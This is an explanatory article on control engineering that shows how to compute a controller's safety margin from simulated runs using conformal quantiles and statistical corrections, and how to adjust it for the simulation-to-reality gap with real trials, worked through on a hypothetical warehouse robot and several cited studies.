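# Setting a control system's safety margins from simulation and reducing them with real-world data

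## What a safety margin is and why the first one comes from simulation

In control engineering, a safety margin is the extra distance, time or other reserve that a controller keeps beyond what its model predicts it needs. A driver who expects to stop within 30 metres and leaves 40 keeps a margin of 10 metres. Automatic controllers need a margin because their models are never exact. An engineer has to set it before the machine first runs, when there are no measurements of the machine in operation. One method is to calculate the margin from simulated runs, enlarge it to allow for the simulator's errors, and reduce it as real measurements arrive.

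### The parts of a control system

A control system consists of a machine or process and a controller, the device or program that steers it. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the state of a small car on a race track has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The action is what the controller sets, which for the car is its forward acceleration and its turning acceleration. Constraints are limits the system must respect, such as the edges of the track. The model is a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and the action.

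A disturbance is any influence on the state that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a slope in the floor. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also counts the model's own error as a disturbance. It writes the next state as f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the action and w is everything that pushes the system off its predicted course.

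A hypothetical warehouse robot must stop before it reaches an obstacle. It drives at 2 m/s, and its nominal deceleration, taken from its data sheet, is 2 m/s². The model is the basic formula for stopping distance, v²/(2a), which gives 4/4 = 1.0 m.

The robot can satisfy its constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. When it is half a metre from a rack and moving towards it at 2 m/s, it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the collision. Control theorists therefore work with a safe set, which Wang and colleagues define as a set of states that satisfy the constraints and from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set. In the model, the edge of the robot's safe set at 2 m/s is 1.0 m from the rack.

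### Why a model's error forces a margin, and what the margin costs

If the model is wrong, the edge is somewhere else. Suppose that dust on the floor cuts the deceleration to 1.6 m/s². The robot then needs 4/3.2 = 1.25 m to stop. If it starts to brake 1.1 m from the rack, which is safe according to the model, it hits the rack.

Besides dust, *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) gives several reasons why a controller that respects its limits on paper may break them in operation: the model differs from the plant, its constraints may differ from the real ones, outside disturbances affect the plant, and the controller's estimate of the state contains errors. Sensor measurements are also inexact. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a note from the German statutory accident insurers, covers the scanners that stop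 driverless transport vehicles before they hit something. Every distance a scanner measures contains some error, so manufacturers tell users to add a supplementary distance to the detection zone. The insurers' institute found that users often ignored this instruction.

However, a larger margin can make a system slower or less efficient. Suppose the robot can count on 1.5 m of clear floor ahead. With a margin of m metres, it must keep its speed below √(2a(1.5 − m)). A margin of 0.25 m allows about 2.2 m/s and a margin of 0.5 m allows 2.0 m/s, but a margin of 1.0 m allows only 1.4 m/s, so the warehouse moves fewer pallets per hour. In other systems, a larger margin uses more energy. For example, a cooling plant uses extra energy all summer if it holds a room a degree below the permitted maximum.

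### Where the margin sits in three common designs

An engineer can build the margin into the main controller or into a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would violate the margin. The filter needs a fallback controller, which Wang and colleagues call the fallback policy. This is a cautious controller that takes over when the margin might not hold. Three designs cover much of current practice, and each applies the margin at a different point.

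Model predictive control plans a short stretch of the future, carries out the start of the plan, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. The margin moves the constraints inward, so if the rack stands at 10 m, the plan may go no further than, say, 9.7 m. Without a margin, *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) explains, a disturbance can carry the robot over the limit between two plans. The planning problem then has no solution, and the controller has no known action to apply. The guide's remedy is a margin that grows along the plan, because errors accumulate. If disturbances push the robot off its plan at a rate of at most w̄, while feedback shrinks any deviation at a rate ρ, the deviation t seconds ahead stays below (1 − e^(−ρt)) · w̄/ρ. With w̄ = 0.1 m/s and ρ = 0.5 per second (invented values), this bound is 0.08 m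 after one second and never exceeds 0.2 m. The margin for a two-wheeled balancing robot in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) grows in a similar way, but in discrete steps. Each step's margin is 0.815 times the previous one plus the first, so the margin levels off at about 5.4 times its first value. A simpler variant applies the full margin from the first step. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) argues that the growing margin performs better, because the racing car can still use its full capability at the first step of each plan.

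A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. The engineer chooses a function b of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the robot, b can be the distance to the rack minus the predicted stopping distance. In a simple version of the condition from Schoellig and colleagues, b may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per time step, say a fifth. The robot can then drive at full speed far from the rack but approach only very slowly near the edge. If the controller acts every 0.1 s, a robot approaching at a steady 2 m/s loses 0.2 m of b per step, so the filter starts to slow it once b falls below 1.0 m. If the model can be wrong about b by up to 0.05 m in one step, the engineer adds this amount to the condition, so that the predicted next value of b must be at least 0.05 m more than four fifths of its present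 value. The robot then has to start slowing down at b = 1.25 m, which is 0.25 m earlier than without the added margin.

Reachability analysis sets the margin through a bound on the disturbance. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat control as a game between two players, in which the controller steers away from the unsafe states and the disturbance, within its bound, steers towards them. Treating a disturbance such as a dusty floor as an opponent ensures that the analysis covers the worst case within the bound. Solving the game gives an "effective" unsafe set, the states from which the disturbance can force a failure however well the controller acts. If the bound allows the robot's deceleration to fall short by 0.4 m/s², the effective unsafe set at 2 m/s begins 1.25 m from the rack instead of 1.0 m. At 1 m/s the same bound adds only 6 cm, so a single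 bound produces a margin that varies with the state. The drawback is that computing time on a standard grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

All three designs require someone to specify the size of the model's error, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that number. The traditional choice is a worst-case bound, but for a complicated model it can be hard to derive or so large that the machine barely moves. For controlling energy use in buildings, *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) instead sets a separate margin for each stage of the plan, based on its model's observed errors.

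The literature on these designs uses "tightening" in two opposite senses. "Constraint tightening" means moving the constraints inward, which enlarges the safety margin. But a "tight" bound is close to the true value, so engineers who tighten their bound on the model's error end up with a smaller margin. The building-control paper and the paper by Schoellig and colleagues both use the two senses. Writing "enlarging" or "reducing" a margin avoids the confusion.

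### Scores, misses and coverage

To set a margin from observed errors, an engineer needs a way to count them. The score is how much worse the measured outcome was than the model's prediction on one occasion. For the robot, it is the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one. If the model predicts 1 m, a stop that takes 1.25 m has a score of 0.25 m, and a stop that takes 0.9 m has a score of −0.1 m. A miss is an occasion when the score exceeds the margin, so the 1.25 m stop is a miss with a margin of 0.2 m but not with a margin of 0.3 m.

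A miss is not always an accident, since the robot may overrun its margin with three metres of empty floor ahead of it. The count of misses also ignores severity, so a one-centimetre overrun counts the same as a one-metre overrun. An engineer who cares about the difference has to build severity into the score or set a separate limit for large overruns.

The target miss rate, α, is the largest share of occasions on which the engineer accepts a miss. For the robot, α is 5%, so at most 50 stops in a thousand may exceed the margin. Coverage is the share of occasions without a miss, and it should be at least 1 − α, here 95%. This is a weaker guarantee than the worst-case one from reachability analysis, which allows no failures as long as the disturbance stays within its bound. But the engineer can check coverage by counting stops, whereas no number of stops can prove that the disturbance will always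 stay within its bound.

The engineer computes a margin from a collection of scores called the calibration set, which can hold simulated scores, real ones or both. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that use a high quantile of these scores to compute a margin with guaranteed coverage. The methods need no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the inner workings of the model. They do need exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past scores and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Informally, nothing about the next stop distinguishes it in advance from the stops in the calibration set.

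Exchangeability is easy to lose. If the brakes wear, the scores drift upwards over months, and next week's stops no longer resemble last year's. If the calibration set comes from a simulator with a clean floor and the robot works on a dusty floor, the assumption fails at the first real stop.

### The data dilemma

The best calibration set would therefore contain stops by the real robot on its own floor. But to collect them, the robot has to drive and brake near obstacles, so its controller must already have a safety margin. *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* (2021) states that nobody can guarantee safe exploration without some prior information. Its method starts from a rough model with known, possibly large, error bounds. It then designs the first controller as if the disturbance were larger than it is, by exactly the size of the test signal that the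 engineer intends to add. The first margin thus covers both the model's error and the added test signal.

Starting cautiously helps, but the resulting data mostly describe cautious behaviour. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) illustrates this with a drone that learns to land. The first controller may be able to fly only very conservative landings, and the aim is to land faster and faster without crashing. Each faster landing lies partly outside the data from the slower ones, so the paper treats exploration as a problem of shifted data and tries to measure how uncertainty grows with the shift. Similarly, a thousand stops from 1 m/s are weak evidence about how the warehouse robot will stop from 2 m/s. According to *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), guaranteeing safety with only data one can feasibly collect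 was still an open problem.

A simulator can supply the missing prior information. Nothing breaks when a simulated robot hits a rack, so an engineer can run many thousands of stops, including heavily loaded and badly worn cases that would be too risky to test in the warehouse. The method in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (2022), for example, uses a model at intervals during training to simulate where the current controller would take the system. If the simulated run ends in a violation, the method stores it as an example of unsafe behaviour, and a predictive controller chooses the real action instead.

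A first margin can also come from a manufacturer's tolerance or an engineer's experience. Benders and colleagues attribute the success of some earlier robot experiments to a well-tuned distance from obstacles, even though the controller did not explicitly account for disturbances. But a hand-tuned distance has no stated miss rate, and it has to be tuned again for the next robot.

A margin set in simulation is right for the simulated robot, but whether it is right for the real one depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave under the same controller. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey of the field, listed among its open questions whether simulation can be used to find safe hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes in advance, such as a margin. Starting from simulation is still usually better, because the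 engineer only has to learn how far the simulator is off instead of learning from nothing how the robot stops. A modest number of slow, well-guarded real stops can begin to measure that error.

### The order of the steps

For the robot, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute. The engineer simulates many stops, records their scores and computes from them a margin that at most 5% of stops should exceed.
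2. Enlarge. The engineer adds an allowance for the simulation-to-reality gap. The result is the initial margin, the one in force at first deployment, before any real operating data exist.
3. Observe. The robot goes to work with the initial margin, and its software logs the score of every real stop.
4. Reduce. When the real scores justify it, the engineer replaces the baseline, the margin now in use, with a candidate, a less cautious one.
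5. Watch. The engineer keeps comparing the miss rate with the 5% target and has the fallback controller ready. The need is greatest in the change-over, the period in which the margin passes from resting on simulation to resting on real data.

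## Computing the first margin from simulated runs

Computing the first margin takes little arithmetic, but deciding what to record in each simulated stop and what to vary between runs is harder.

### From simulated stops to a margin

The score has to be something the real robot can also measure. A simulator provides the exact friction under each wheel, but the robot in the warehouse can't measure it, so a score based on friction couldn't be compared with a real one. Stopping distance works because the robot's laser scanner can measure it at every stop. A simulated scanner with realistic error should measure the simulated distance, so that the simulated and real scores contain the same measurement noise.

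The next step is domain randomization. Before each run, a program draws the simulator's uncertain parameters at random from a range the engineer believes contains the real values. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats the distribution of these draws as a prior for the real system's unknown parameters, and calls the technique the de facto tool for moving controllers from simulation to reality. For the warehouse robot, the uncertain parameters are the load, the floor's friction and the wear of the brakes. Suppose that together they give a deceleration between 1.4 and 2.0 m/s², with every value equally likely.

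The program then runs the whole system in closed loop, with the controller reacting to what the robot does. This feedback corrects part of every error. If the program replayed a fixed list of actions instead, the errors would accumulate and the margin would be too large. In every run, the robot starts braking from 2 m/s.

After n runs, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the conformal quantile, from the theory of conformal prediction. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. In the example, the margin is the 950th score, 0.40 m, and 49 of the 999 simulated stops exceeded it.

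This margin covers a new simulated stop with a probability of at least 95%. All the runs come from the same random procedure, so if we sort the new score in with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It stays within the margin if it lands in one of the first 950 places, and the chance of that is 950 in 1,000.

The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the 95% point without the "+1" is the 19th score, which covers a new run with a probability of only 19/21, or about 90%. The formula gives the 20th score instead. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a position higher than the number of scores, so no finite margin has the guarantee.

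### Correcting for one fixed calibration set

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the simulator might have produced, but the engineer produces only one and uses its margin for months. If the 999 runs happened to include few slippery floors, the margin is too small at every later stop. By the same counting argument, the true coverage varies from one set of 999 runs to another with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and nearly half of all sets give less than 95%.

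Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, correct for this by taking a higher quantile. They raise the level from 1 − α to

1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where N is the number of runs and β is the accepted chance that the calibration set is an unlucky one. The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share can stray from the true probability. With the correction, the coverage is at least 1 − α for all but a share β of calibration sets.

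For β = 0.05 and N = 999, the extra term is 0.039. The engineer then takes the 989th score instead of the 950th, and the robot's margin grows from 0.40 m to 0.42 m. With fewer than about 640 runs, the corrected position exceeds the number of scores, so there is again no finite margin. Simulated stops take little compute, so the engineer can run 100,000 of them, which reduces the extra term to 0.004 and brings the corrected margin back to 0.40 m, to the nearest centimetre.

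Lee and colleagues tested the correction on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The unknown is how hard the car ahead will brake. Their method uses 10,000 samples of that car's acceleration to compute a braking level the car will rarely exceed. A safety filter then limits the following car's acceleration, and each additional 1 m/s² of assumed braking lowers the limit by 1 m/s².

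The target was for at least 85% of calibration sets to lead to a controller that kept the system safe throughout at least 80% of the ten-step stretches that began in a safe state. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second. Over ten steps, the 80% requirement allows a miss rate of 2.2% per step, which the correction lowers to about 0.8%.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, each with a new calibration set that stayed fixed for 1,000 steps. At least 85% of the trials had to reach the 80% target. With the correction, 99.97% did, compared with only 52.23% without it. The correction raised the assumed braking from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s² on average, a modest increase given that a worst-case design would have to assume 8 m/s².

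The gap between 99.97% and 85% suggests that the correction is larger than it needs to be, and the paper leaves less conservative corrections to future work. The simulation is also unrealistic in drawing the lead car's acceleration afresh every hundredth of a second, since a real driver who brakes usually keeps braking for a second or more. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover accelerations that depend on earlier ones, or a change in how the lead car drives. The trials are therefore good evidence that the correction works statistically, but weak evidence about safety on a road.

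Running more simulations reduces sampling error, which comes from seeing only some of the runs the simulator could produce. It doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. If the simulated floor is cleaner than the real one, 100,000 runs give a precise margin for the simulated floor, but that margin may be wrong for the real one.

### Back-offs from repeated simulation

The calculation so far needs only one batch of runs. Every stop starts from 2 m/s whatever the margin is, so the margin does not affect the scores. In many systems, a larger margin changes what the controller does, and that changes the scores. In *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019) therefore simulate again after each change to their margins, which they call back-offs.

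Their controller uses model predictive control with a Gaussian process as the model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a function to measured data and gives the uncertainty of the fit at each point, so it describes a family of plants that could have produced the data. The back-offs come from the following steps.

1. The program draws many possible plants from the Gaussian process. It builds each one state by state and adds every drawn state to that plant's data, so that the plant behaves consistently throughout the run.
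2. It runs the controller on each plant without any back-offs. For each constraint and each time step, it compares a high quantile of the constraint's values with the value that the model predicted. The difference is a provisional back-off.
3. It multiplies all the provisional back-offs by one common factor, runs the controller on every plant again, and counts the runs that broke no constraint at any time.
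4. It adjusts the factor by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval between a factor that is too small and one that is too large. It stops when a cautious estimate of the success rate reaches the target.

The cautious estimate is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, whereas Lee and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. The exact calculation is less conservative. For the robot's 999 runs and the same 95% confidence, it gives the 961st score instead of the 989th. Strictly, the bound applies only to back-offs fixed before the runs that test them, so an engineer who has tried several factors should check the final one on fresh runs.

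Bradford and colleagues applied the method to a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant for food and cosmetics. A batch lasts 240 hours. Every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate to maximize the amount of product at the end of the batch. The nitrate concentration has to stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass may not exceed 11 mg/g. The program computes all the back-offs before the batch starts, so they add almost no computation during the batch.

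One version of the controller keeps its original model for the whole batch, and the other learns by updating the model after every measurement. If the real controller will learn during the batch, the simulated one should too. Otherwise the back-offs have to cover errors that the real controller would have corrected. Bradford and colleagues present learning as a way to make the back-offs less conservative, but they warn that it can make the controller slower and less reliable.

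The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process correctly describes the uncertainty about the plant. This condition is like the one on the robot's simulator, and simulating more batches cannot test it.

### Penalising states where simulators disagree

An engineer can also build caution into the controller during training. SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error. The controller should collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions, or another measure of harm, within a set limit.

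Ordinary domain randomization keeps the average cost over many random simulators within the budget. As and colleagues prove that the real system can still go over budget, even when every simulator is close to reality. In a numerical version of their example, the budget allows a costly state 55% of the time. One action leads to that state 55% of the time in every simulator but 60% of the time in reality. Training selects this action because it earns the most reward, and the real system goes over budget. Another action, with rates of 50% in simulation and 55% in reality, would have been safe, but training doesn't select it because it earns less reward.

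SPiDR changes only the cost, so it works with existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. At each step of a simulated run, the program uses several other random simulators to predict the next state from the current state and action. It computes the variance of their predictions for each state variable and adds these variances to get v. It then replaces the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets how cautious the controller should be. For the warehouse robot, the simulators' predictions would be similar for a gentle stop with an empty pallet and different for hard braking with a full load. The trained controller would then tend to avoid braking hard with a full load.

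Under the safety theorem, the real system's expected cost stays within the budget if the penalty is large enough. The penalty must be at least a constant times the largest distance, across all states and actions, between the real system's probability distribution over next states and the one a simulator predicts. The constant depends on how far ahead the training looks and how steeply future costs change with the state.

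Nobody can compute that distance without real data, so SPiDR uses λv in its place. The paper proves that this substitute is adequate when the real system lies close to the average of the random simulators and λ is large enough. However, its bound on the distance also includes a term for the remaining gap between simulation and reality, which v does not measure. If all the simulators share the same error, their predictions agree, so v is small and the penalty does not account for that error.

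In their first tests of SPiDR, As and colleagues used six simulated tasks in which the test simulator differed from the training simulators. SPiDR kept within the cost limit on all six, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed to do so on any of them. In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of predicting simulators, eight were enough for safety, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

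They then trained controllers purely in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization had met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR also did the task better on the race car, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. With RAMU, a rival method, at its default settings, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling.

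The differences are large, but the car had only five trials and the walking robot ten. With no falls in ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fall rate is still 26%. SPiDR also limits an average cost and does not produce a margin in metres. An engineer who needs a stated miss rate can train the controller with SPiDR and then compute the conformal quantile from simulated runs of the trained controller.

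### How wide to randomise

The margin depends largely on the range of the random parameters. The table shows three ranges for the robot's deceleration, with every value in a range equally likely. On the dusty floor, the robot decelerates at 1.6 m/s² and travels 0.25 m farther than predicted.

| Simulated deceleration | Margin for 95% coverage | Distance at which braking starts | Stops on the dusty floor |
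|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 2.0 m/s² | 0.17 m | 1.17 m | All are misses |
| 1.4 to 2.0 m/s² | 0.40 m | 1.40 m | None are misses |
| 1.0 to 2.0 m/s² | 0.90 m | 1.90 m | None are misses |

The narrow range leaves out the dusty floor, so the robot misses every time it drives there. The wide range is safe but slows the robot. With 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, a margin of 0.40 m lets the robot drive at its full 2 m/s, whereas a margin of 0.90 m limits it to about 1.5 m/s.

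Randomizing the simulator too widely also harms controllers that learn from the simulated runs. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, point out that very broad randomization can include situations that no controller could handle, which makes training more erratic and performance worse. In SPiDR, a wider range makes the simulators' predictions differ more, so the penalty grows and the controller may avoid safe states. If the range is wide enough, no controller can meet the budget. As and colleagues suggest either improving the simulator or learning carefully on the real system.

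No general formula gives the right width. Curcio and colleagues say the choice depends on the problem, and As and colleagues expect engineers to rely on what they know about the real system. For the warehouse robot, engineers would weigh the loads, measure the slopes and find out how worn the brakes may get before a mechanic replaces them. Each of these checks can justify a narrower range.

Even with a well-chosen range, the 5% is an average over the whole range, and an individual robot can miss far more often. The simulator draws new brakes for every stop, but a real robot keeps the same ones. Suppose that one robot always decelerates at 1.42 m/s², which is inside the range of 1.4 to 2.0. It takes 1.41 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it overruns the 0.40 m margin by about a centimetre every time. Its miss rate is 100%, even though the rate across a large fleet with varied brakes may be 5%.

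To guard against this, the engineer can separate the parameters that stay fixed for one robot from those that change between stops. For each simulated robot, the program computes a quantile over that robot's stops, and the engineer uses the largest of these quantiles. In the example, where only the brakes vary, this gives a margin of 0.43 m.

Misses can also cluster in one type of stop. If 100 of the 999 simulated stops are made with a heavy load and 40 of the 49 misses occur in those stops, heavy stops have a miss rate of 40%, although the overall rate is on target. A separate margin for heavy loads solves this if the engineer simulates enough heavy stops to compute it.

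### Verifying an operating region in simulation

Curcio and colleagues increase the width in stages rather than fixing it in advance, and they test the controller at each stage. They start with a small region of starting states, derived from a linear model of the system, and train a neural-network controller on scenarios from this region. Each scenario combines a starting state with a random disturbance. They then sample new scenarios and check whether any violate the safety limits or a minimum performance requirement. If any do, they add those scenarios to the training set and resume training. When a test finds no violations, they stretch the region along one axis and repeat the process, stopping when they can't extend it along any axis.

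If a controller completes 459 independent simulated scenarios without a violation, we can conclude with 99% confidence that its true violation rate is at most 1%. If the rate were above 1%, the chance of that result would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. Scenarios run before a change to the controller don't count toward the 459.

Curcio and colleagues applied the method at these settings to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor drone. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the region from the linear model for the cart, and 224.04 times as large for the drone. The drone's figure is larger because its state has twelve variables, while the cart's has four. If the increase is spread evenly over the variables, both figures amount to stretching each axis by a factor of about 1.57.

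Four controllers trained with standard reinforcement-learning methods failed the same test, even in the original small regions. They broke the safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of the cart scenarios and in 5.3% to 47.6% of the drone scenarios. All four had been trained with domain randomization, and their learning curves had levelled off. A controller trained on varied simulators therefore still needs a separate test on new scenarios.

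The researchers then ran the verified controllers on a real cart and a real drone, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The verified controllers coped with the fan on both machines, while the controller from the linear model failed on the drone. Adding noise to the sensors and actions during training made the drone fly more smoothly but take longer to complete the course.

The controllers from the first stage did less well. They had passed the same 1% test on the small region, but neither of the two drone versions could complete a flight course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to the real machine, and they propose using its size to measure readiness. The drones may also have failed simply because the course took them outside the small region. In either case, a verified miss rate applies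 only to the simulator and region used to verify it. The robot's 0.40 m applies to simulated stops from 2 m/s with decelerations between 1.4 and 2.0 m/s², so an engineer who raises the speed limit has to simulate again.

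## Enlarging the margin for the simulator's errors

The 0.40 m margin covers simulated stops, but more simulated runs cannot show whether it covers real ones. For that, the engineer needs either an assumption about the size of the simulator's errors or measurements of the real robot.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured how far coverage can fall when it is calibrated only on simulated data. He trained neural networks on computer-generated images to estimate a satellite's position and orientation, then used 1,000 more generated images to compute regions that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The regions did so on new generated images, but on real photographs of a satellite mockup they contained it in only 21–38% of cases under soft light and 9–15% under a harsh lamp, depending on the version of the network. The real and generated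 images covered the same range of distances and differed only in appearance. Dolgov deliberately used a simple design, so a better network might lose less coverage.

The operator gets no warning of such a failure because the computed regions keep a plausible size and shape, as *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out. A system can also perform its task well while violating its safety limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, gives the example of a robot that places objects as accurately as before but exceeds its force limits.

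### Assuming a limit on the gap

The simplest correction rests on an assumption and needs no real data. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the total variation between the simulated and real scores is at most ε. Then no event is more than ε less likely in reality than in simulation. One such event is that the score stays within the margin. If a margin covers simulated stops with probability 1 − α, it therefore covers real stops with probability at least

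1 − α − ε.

To get 95% coverage in reality, the engineer has to aim for higher coverage in simulation by calibrating at α − ε instead of α. With α = 5% and ε = 3%, the engineer calibrates at 2%, so the conformal quantile is the score at position 1,000 × 0.98 = 980 instead of 950.

The engineer knows that rain comes in at the loading door, but the simulated floor was always dry. Before applying the correction, the engineer adds wet patches to about 3% of the simulated stops, where the deceleration can fall below 1.4 m/s², and repeats the 999 runs. The 950th score rises only from 0.40 m to 0.42 m, but the 980th score, which is used as the initial margin, is 0.55 m. With 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, this margin limits the robot to 1.95 m/s, slightly below its full speed of 2 m/s.

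In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use this correction to predict failures while a system is running. They also point out that a limit on the gap between whole trajectories applies to anything computed from them. If an engineer can justify ε for the robot's complete movements, the same ε holds for its stopping distances.

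However, Zhao and colleagues and *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) both take ε as given. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm, which can confirm the arithmetic but can't show what ε should be for a real arm. For the warehouse robot, ε = 0.03 is justified if at most 3 stops in 100 happen in conditions that the simulator leaves out, and the rest follow the simulated distribution. The engineer may have good reasons to believe this, but needs data from real stops to test it.

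If ε is larger than α, no finite margin has the guarantee. With ε = 0.06, for example, the real robot could behave like the simulated one at 94% of stops and slide any distance at the other 6%, so no margin could keep the misses to 5%. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives a rank of 1,000 among 999 scores, so there is no finite margin there either. As ε approaches 0.05, the smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 runs without a correction to 49 at ε = 0.03 and 199 at ε = 0.045. In one example, Lindemann and colleagues estimate from data that the total variation is about 0.129, which would be too large for the robot's 5% target.

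Total variation is also a poor measure of small, regular errors. If the real robot always needed 1 cm more than the simulated one to stop, the total variation between their scores would be about 0.03. If it needed 5 cm more, the total variation would be about 0.15 and the correction would give no finite margin, even though adding 5 cm to the margin would be enough. The correction suits a simulator that is usually right but occasionally badly wrong, and measuring the error in metres is better for one that is always slightly wrong.

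### Measuring the gap with a few real trials

To measure the gap, the engineer runs N independent, supervised trials in which the real robot brakes in front of a foam block instead of a rack. Each trial gives a discrepancy, the amount by which the real result was worse than predicted. The engineer uses the largest discrepancy as the bound.

The reasoning is the same as for the 459 simulated scenarios. If a new discrepancy exceeds some level with probability p, all N discrepancies fall below that level with probability (1 − p)^N. So with confidence

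1 − (1 − p)^N,

the bound covers a new discrepancy with probability at least 1 − p. For 95% coverage, 59 trials are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, which gives 95% confidence. For 99% coverage at the same confidence, the engineer needs 299 trials.

The calculation works for any distribution of errors, provided the trials are independent and resemble the later operation, so 59 stops on a dry floor cannot justify a margin for a wet one. The bound also depends only on the trial with the largest discrepancy, so if a wheel locks once, that stop can set the margin. With 93 trials, the engineer can discard the largest discrepancy, use the second largest, and still have 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

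If the discrepancy is just the robot's score, the largest of 59 real scores is itself a margin, and the simulator isn't used. But the trials then have to include heavy loads, worn brakes and wet patches in realistic proportions, which is what the engineer wanted to avoid by simulating.

A compromise is to compare each real stop with a simulated stop under the same conditions, then add a bound on the discrepancy to a bound on the simulated score. The real robot can exceed the total only if one of the two bounds fails, so the miss rates add up. For example, the 960th simulated score allows 4% of misses and the largest of 299 discrepancies allows 1%, with 95% confidence, for a total of 5%. This works if the simulator draws loads and floors in the proportions found in the warehouse.

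*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes matched trials that move the same red box from the same starting position in simulation and in reality. Such trials can be hard to arrange in robot testing, and may be impossible when nobody can reliably reproduce a real situation in the simulator. The alternative is to assume the size of the gap between simulation and reality. The certificate is then valid only if the assumption is correct, and a cautious assumption makes it less precise.

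### Feeding the measured gap back into the simulator

A measured gap between the simulator and the real machine is more useful if the engineer can apply it to controllers that have not yet run on the machine. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this by adding the gap to the simulator as a disturbance. The engineer then tests the controllers in simulation alone.

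The study used a four-legged walking robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. It used the same simple model for both, in which a robot has a position and a heading, drives forward at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate. The model leaves out the walking robot's legs.

To measure each discrepancy between the model and the robot, the researchers sent the robot to a random point and gave it a random command. They compared its measured position and heading with the model's prediction after 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the walking robot. They then held the command for longer so that the next measurement would be nearly independent of the last.

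On the Robotarium they made 2,400 measurements and computed the bound from the first 600. The largest discrepancy was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. By the formula above, this bound covers at least 99.5% of new discrepancies with 95% confidence, and the full set of 2,400 was consistent with this. For the walking robot they made 100 measurements, enough to cover 97% of new discrepancies with the same confidence.

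At every step, the corrected simulator adds a random disturbance no larger than the bound. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each machine. They kept controllers that reached a goal without a collision in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence. The courses were random, with ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots in the Robotarium and five fixed obstacles for the walking robot. Without further adjustment, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the real Robotarium and all 10 on the real walking robot.

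These results are encouraging, but the real failure rates could still be as high as about 7% and 26%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the 99% might suggest, because the 99.5% applies to a single step and a run could last 200 steps. If the errors were independent and each stayed within the bound exactly 99.5% of the time, all 200 would stay within it in only 37% of runs.

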